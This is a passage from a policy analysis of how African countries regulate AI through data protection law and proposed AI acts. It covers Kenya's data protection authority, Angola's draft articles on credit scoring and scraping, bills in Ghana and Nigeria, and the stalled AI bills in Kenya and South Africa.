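King'ori told TechCabal that most of these regulators are still new. Kenya's first Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, is only now leaving after six years. She recalled in allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026) that some institutions answered her office's first letters by asking "Who are you?" Her nominated successor, Lydia Chelagat, faces vetting by the National Assembly, according to Kevin Ngugi's *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya's Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait* (2026).

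Shortages of money and staff are a more serious problem than age. Tsebee and Oloyede report that Nigeria's government was sued for not funding its authority, and that Mauritius's authority complained that a budget cut had made it harder to hire competent staff. They also cite a report by KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy group, which found that limited funding and staffing affected the Kenyan authority's independence. Paul Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, adds that many oversight bodies answer to political appointees instead of parliament.

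None of these accounts gives an authority's budget or headcount, so the objection rests more on consistent testimony than on measurement. The available figures cover related matters. When Tsebee and Oloyede counted 39 countries with data protection laws, only 33 had established or designated an authority. Kenya's national AI strategy is estimated to cost KSh152 billion over five years, but Kimumwe found no dedicated funding for it in the 2026/27 budget. That is a shortfall in AI policy generally and doesn't show whether the authority itself is underfunded.

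Uncertainty about legal powers can also weaken an authority. In 2025 Kenya's High Court dismissed a petition arguing that the country's data protection authority was using powers reserved for the court, as the law firm Oraro's *High Court Affirms Extent of ODPC's Powers and Jurisdiction* explains. But a judge later set aside the authority's award of KSh1.25 million against a clinic over its security cameras, because the clinic had not had a proper hearing. The judge also observed that the act gives the authority no express power to decide damages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*. If other judges agree, people wronged by a scoring system may have to go to court for compensation.

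However, the authorities decide more cases than they used to. In 2024, Akana and King'ori found few AI-specific actions. By March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum could describe many decisions in Kenya alone, and so many appeals that practitioners were proposing a special tribunal to relieve the High Court. That much litigation shows that Kenya's authority has at least some capacity.

But the decisions have mostly concerned facts that are easy to prove. An investigator can use screenshots and official records to establish that a school posted a photograph, that a lender sent threats or that a company never registered. Showing that a credit model disadvantages women requires access to the model, data on its results and someone who can analyse them. None of the cases above involved such an examination. Kassait has warned that limited technical capacity weakens Kenya's position in negotiations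 with global technology firms, as reported in allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Some lenders have also broken the law repeatedly, which suggests that penalties do not always deter even simple violations.

The draft guidance partly makes up for the shortage of experts by making companies test their own systems for bias, keep records and explain their decisions. A small authority can then penalise a company whose assessment is missing, much as the court did with Worldcoin. It would have far more trouble with a lender whose paperwork is complete but whose model is biased.

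## Amending data protection laws or passing AI acts

Governments are rewriting their data protection laws mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI, as the seven reforms in the Future of Privacy Forum's March study show. But even a law that already applies to a credit-scoring model can leave the lender easy ways around it, such as having applicants tick a consent box. Angola's draft is the most detailed attempt to close these loopholes.

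### Angola's draft

Angola's data protection agency consulted the public in March and April 2025 on revising the country's 2011 law. That law already includes a right to "non-automated individual decisions", according to the law firm CMS, so the draft builds on an existing right. The Future of Privacy Forum highlights six articles.

Article 23, on credit scoring, would require lenders to get consent before processing credit and solvency data, and would give applicants a right not to undergo fully automated evaluations that could profile them negatively. The lender would have to explain the algorithm and criteria. If it refused a loan because of a credit report, it would have to say so, identify where the report came from and give the applicant access to it. Article 23 names the sector, which avoids the argument possible under a right modelled on the GDPR over whether a refusal is significant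 enough for the right to apply. Access to the report may be the most useful part, because an applicant can spot a wrongly recorded debt more easily than a flaw in an algorithm. The consent requirement is less useful, since people who need a loan will usually agree.

Article 33 contains the general right, which extends to "semi-automated" decisions. This would help where a clerk approves whatever the software recommends, but read literally it also covers a loan officer who considers a score and then deliberates at length before deciding. The exceptions for contracts and explicit consent remain, and a company that relies on them must explain its criteria and procedures but need not reveal trade secrets. The Forum mentions only decisions with legal effects, while TechCabal also includes those with significant effects. The difference matters because refusing a loan arguably doesn't change the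 applicant's legal position.

Article 36 of Angola's proposed AI law would prohibit AI systems that compromise privacy, exploit vulnerabilities or lead to illegitimate or discriminatory profiling. The prohibition would apply even to systems that make no decisions, unlike a GDPR-style right. According to Oloyede and Adaramola's *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence* (Tech Hive Advisory), it would also cover "social scoring", the practice of classifying people by their behaviour or personality.

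Article 37 lets people ask for clear information about an AI system, challenge its decisions and demand human participation. It also gives them a right to fair and equal treatment. Their right to an explanation covers recommendations and predictions as well as decisions. The loan applicant's brother, whom the software predicted to be short of money, could therefore ask the lender to explain the prediction if he learned of it.

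Article 38 requires organisations involved in AI systems to manage data in ways that prevent discrimination, to tell users that a service uses AI if this isn't obvious, and to build in ways to explain results. Oloyede and Adaramola describe these duties as applying to anyone who produces, provides or operates AI. A developer that sells a scoring model to a bank would then have its own obligations, even though the bank is the controller.

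Article 82 makes it a crime to scrape, copy or transfer personal data for any purpose without legal authorisation or the person's consent. It doesn't mention AI, but it would cover much of the scraping developers do to train models, which a right concerning automated decisions does not cover. Offenders face prison or fines, and the penalties double if they bypassed security measures, sought financial gain or took sensitive data. Most commercial developers would meet the financial gain condition. The article also looks too broad, since an academic who collected public posts to study hate speech would apparently need authorisation or consent too.

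Angola has drafted both a revised data protection law and an AI act, although the Forum and TechCabal present it as having chosen the first instead of the second. The AI bill that Oloyede and Adaramola review would make developers and providers strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove fault, and require them to carry insurance. It would also let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment, within limits. A developer who scraped a news site could therefore comply with the AI bill but face prison under Article 82 if the articles named living people.

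### Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya

Ghana's Data Protection Bill, 2025, covers AI and other new technologies that process personal data. Automated decisions would have to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight, and controllers making them would have to use privacy-enhancing technologies. Unlike the right in the 2012 act, these duties would not depend on a request from the person affected.

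The more unusual proposal is to make personal data the property of the person it describes. Companies and public bodies would be custodians with a duty of care and would not gain ownership by processing the data. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect AI development and the reuse of data. Ownership could limit developers' access to data, because owners can refuse them, or increase it, because owners can usually sell and poor people might sell cheaply. Worldcoin's exchange of tokens for iris scans was close to such a sale.

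The Ghanaian bill would also remove a safeguard in the 2012 act, which requires an organisation to have a minister's certificate before it can rely on the national security exemption. A security agency could then use facial recognition under the exemption without a minister's approval.

In Nigeria, bill HB.2436 would require app developers to register with the data protection authority, keep registers of their processing, build consent screens and carry out an impact assessment every year. It would also tighten the rules on sharing data with third parties. These requirements are not specific to AI, but a yearly assessment suits scoring models because a lender may retrain them several times after launch. Civil society groups have criticised the other Nigerian bill, on local offices for social media companies, saying it may go beyond the purpose of a data protection law. Nigerian governments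 have tried to control social media mostly through bans on national security grounds, so the critics have some reason to worry about what else legislators might attach to such a law.

Kenya's proposals are mainly about procedure. Foreign companies would have to prove they are registered locally before registering as data controllers or processors, the authority would gain discretion over fines, and a new board would oversee its daily operations. The Data Protection and Governance Society of Kenya also wants to repeal section 54 of the act, which lets the Data Commissioner exempt organisations from some provisions. According to TechCabal, the changes would let people object to decisions made solely by AI, though section 35 already gives Kenyans much the same right.

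None of the four proposals is known to have become law:

| Proposal | Main change for AI | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Angola, revision of the 2011 law | Separate rules on AI, credit scoring and scraping | Consultation closed in April 2025; approval awaited |
| Ghana, Data Protection Bill, 2025 | Explanation, challenge and human oversight; ownership of data | Consultation closed in November 2025; the 2012 act apparently still in force |
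| Nigeria, HB.2436 | Yearly impact assessments by app developers | Little news of progress by March 2026 |
| Kenya, amendments to the 2019 act | Few changes specific to AI | Under negotiation in March 2026 |

Indirect evidence suggests that Ghana's new bill has not replaced the 2012 act. The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026) reported on December 1 that six members of parliament had proposed amending the act to restrict transfers of medical data, which they would be unlikely to do if the new bill had replaced it. The Parliament of Ghana's *Privacy Notice* also still cites the 2012 act.

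Amending an existing law has not so far proved quicker than passing a comprehensive AI framework, though TechCabal describes such frameworks as slow to develop. Angola's consultation ended ten months before Kenya published its AI bill, and neither country has a new law yet. The reforms that passed, in Botswana and Seychelles, were general overhauls. They have probably done more to regulate AI than the drafts that mention it, because their impact assessments are now law.

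Data protection authorities can also apply their existing powers to AI. Nigeria's authority has announced that it will use the compliance audit reports controllers submit to judge whether they meet AI-related obligations. Tech Hive Advisory notes that this extends the audit beyond its original statutory purpose. This approach is quick, but a company could challenge it in court.

### Should enforcement come first?

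Melody Musoni, who co-wrote the November survey of African AI and data governance, argued in *Looking into the crystal ball* that African countries should not make AI acts a priority. Musoni wrote it for the think tank ECDPM while Kenya was investigating Worldcoin, and saw enforcing data protection law as the first step towards regulating AI. In Musoni's view, countries without such a law should pass one, and those with one should give their authority independence, funding and the power to impose fines large enough to deter foreign companies. Meanwhile, authorities could pool their expertise and draft model rules on technologies such as facial recognition, and governments could test AI products under existing law in supervised trials called regulatory sandboxes. AI acts could follow, based on the results of those trials.

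The Worldcoin judgment later gave this view some support, because ordinary data protection duties were enough to stop the project in Kenya. Legislators have also done much of the first task. Musoni counted 18 African countries without a data protection law, and CIPIT counted seven in April 2026. Enforcement has moved more slowly, and Musoni does not specify how good it must become before a country should turn to AI, so a government could use the argument to postpone an AI act indefinitely. Better enforcement also can't help where the law contains no relevant duty.

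Genga (2025), in *A review of the adequacy of Kenya's and South Africa's data protection*, sets two conditions for existing laws to address discrimination against disabled people. First, the law should treat information about disability as sensitive data and restrict its use, because employers cannot hold a disability against an applicant if they do not know about it. Second, the law should make a narrow exception for audits, because companies need this information to check whether their software rejects disabled people more often.

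The two conditions conflict, which creates a practical problem for Kenya's authority. In its draft guidance, the authority expects companies to test their systems for bias, but a lender can't test for bias against blind applicants without knowing which applicants are blind. Keeping a disability secret also offers limited protection against software that can infer it. Genga gives the example of an algorithm that detects a visual impairment from a person's use of a screen reader, and discusses Mobley v Workday, an American case in which a job applicant alleges that screening software could infer his disability from a personality test and other information. Neither Kenya nor South Africa has had a comparable case, and Genga calls data protection law "largely untested" as a tool against discrimination. An amendment that allowed companies to run these bias tests could meet the second condition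 without an AI act. Anti-discrimination law, which Genga considers the other main tool in both countries, could address some of the remaining problems.

Salami and Nwankwo (2024), in *Regulating the privacy aspects of artificial intelligence systems in Nigeria*, argue that Nigeria's AI strategy and data protection framework "might be inadequate" for AI. They say AI strains the usual data protection principles because it finds hidden patterns, its workings are opaque, and developers tend to collect too much data and reuse it for new purposes. They wrote when Nigeria had just passed its 2023 data protection act and left an older regulation in force, so some of the uncertainty they describe came from the overlap between the two and not from AI.

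Their list of AI systems used in Nigeria also bears on whether data protection law can cover all harms from AI, a question they don't pursue. One system helps banks spot suspicious transactions, which clearly involves personal data. Others find good sites for solar power or advise farmers on which crops suit their soil. If the crop software is wrong, a farmer can lose a season's income without anyone having misused personal data. An amendment to a data protection law wouldn't naturally cover this, but an AI act could. The Forum reports that some national strategies express doubt about whether rules on automated decisions are enough. That doubt may concern such harms, though the Forum does not specify.

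### The European model

Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, who also co-wrote the study of Kenyan loan apps, agree that Africa needs AI legislation, but in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) they object to how governments are pursuing it. Their main example is data protection, one of the areas where many countries have not enforced their existing technology laws. A new AI act might also go unenforced.

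Yilma and Mutung'u also object to copying Europe. The Kenyan and Ethiopian AI bills both follow the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that pose unacceptable risks and sets requirements for less dangerous ones. They accept that this approach may suit Europe but doubt that it suits countries with weak regulators, informal data flows and people who have little chance to use their rights. They want legislators to find out first how companies and governments use AI in Africa, who controls the data and who suffers when systems fail. Content moderation software, for instance, works poorly in African languages.

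The argument about copying applies equally to data protection law, as Yilma and Mutung'u recognise. They suggest that its European origins may explain why it is poorly implemented. If so, that is a problem for King'ori's case, which relies on those laws, but shortages of money and staff would hamper a home-grown law too. Local rules are also hard to separate from European ones. Even Angola's article on credit scoring has a European parallel, since the EU's AI Act also treats credit scoring as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. A borrowed rule can still suit a country, provided its legislators have checked that the problem exists there.

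### Where the AI bills stand

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, shows what an AI act might add. According to Nyarangi's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (2026), its sponsor, Senator Karen Nyamu, wants it to address gaps in existing laws, including the Data Protection Act. The bill, as summarised in the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), would create an AI Commissioner to sort systems into four levels of risk. High-risk systems would include those used in finance, healthcare, employment and agriculture, so the crop software could fall under the bill even if it used no personal data. Their providers and users would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before deployment, or face a fine of up to KSh5 million, two years in prison, or both. Where AI affected employment, providers would also have to assess likely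 job losses and help to retrain workers, which no data protection law requires.

The bill has stalled. It had its first reading on April 2, and in August Mzalendo's tracking page, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), listed it as awaiting a second. In October, Kevin Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026) reported that the Senate's technology committee had rejected the bill because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi thinks the concern has some basis, since Kenya's AI sector consists largely of startups without legal departments, but adds that the gap in the law remains. The committee wants to see a national policy first, and the government opened a consultation on that policy in the spring.

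South Africa is further behind, because it has neither a bill nor a policy. The cabinet approved a draft AI policy for public comment, and the government published it on April 10. News24 then found that the draft cited nonexistent academic journals. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on April 26, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the document, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The formal notice of withdrawal followed on June 12, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

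Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that a new draft of the country's AI policy is due before the cabinet by March 2027, and that public comment will open only after that. Members of parliament are meanwhile considering a dedicated AI act. When their communications committee asked about the new draft in November, officials replied that they had no mandate to brief it, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. South Africa is therefore unlikely to pass soon the act that its earlier framework envisaged as a complement to its data protection law.

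Progress elsewhere is less clear. Yilma and Mutung'u wrote in June that Ethiopia had tabled a bill and that Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria were considering legislation. Oloyede and Adaramola say the last three already have specific proposals, and list Mauritius, Namibia, Uganda and Zimbabwe among the countries that have announced plans or begun discussions. Egypt has also published guidelines on trustworthy AI, and Gabon is drafting an amendment to its communications code that would prohibit certain deepfakes and require labels on AI-generated content, according to Tech Hive Advisory.

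King'ori's organisation stated in March 2026 that no AI-specific law in Africa guided the development and deployment of high-risk systems. No AI act reported since then has made this out of date. The statement is well supported for Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, but less certain for Ethiopia and Angola, which both have full drafts and whose parliaments get less coverage in English.

### Who would enforce an AI act

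Kenya's bill would give the data protection authority a minor role. Its representative would sit with officials, county nominees and outside experts on a committee that advises the AI Commissioner. Users and providers of high-risk AI would have to comply with the Data Protection Act, as they already must. The bill would also let the Commissioner delegate powers to another statutory regulator, so the data protection authority could take on more work, but only at the Commissioner's discretion.

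A lender with an automated scoring system would then answer to two regulators. It would owe an impact assessment under each law, and a rejected applicant could complain to either office. According to the Parliament of Kenya's digest, the AI Commissioner would review the assessments for public-sector systems, so the lender's would not automatically be reviewed. The new office would also depend partly on money from the National Assembly, and Kenya's existing data protection authority is already short of funds and staff. For private lending, at least, hiring a few people at the existing authority who can examine a model looks like the cheaper improvement.

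In Angola, by contrast, a new AI authority would supervise AI as a product, including its safety, while the data protection agency would enforce the AI rules in the revised data protection law. Oloyede and Adaramola admire the combination but warn of disputes over jurisdiction, and both bodies would need experts, who are scarce. The two drafts overlap considerably, since both let people demand an explanation of an automated decision and human involvement in it.

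Chad's Senate has adopted a bill that gives the existing data protection authority oversight of AI systems, which avoids the cost of a second regulator. But according to Tech Hive Advisory, the bill also makes the authority responsible for cybercrime, drones, social networks and the protection of the "national information space". These tasks would leave it less time to oversee automated decisions, and it might end up policing what people post online as well as protecting their data.
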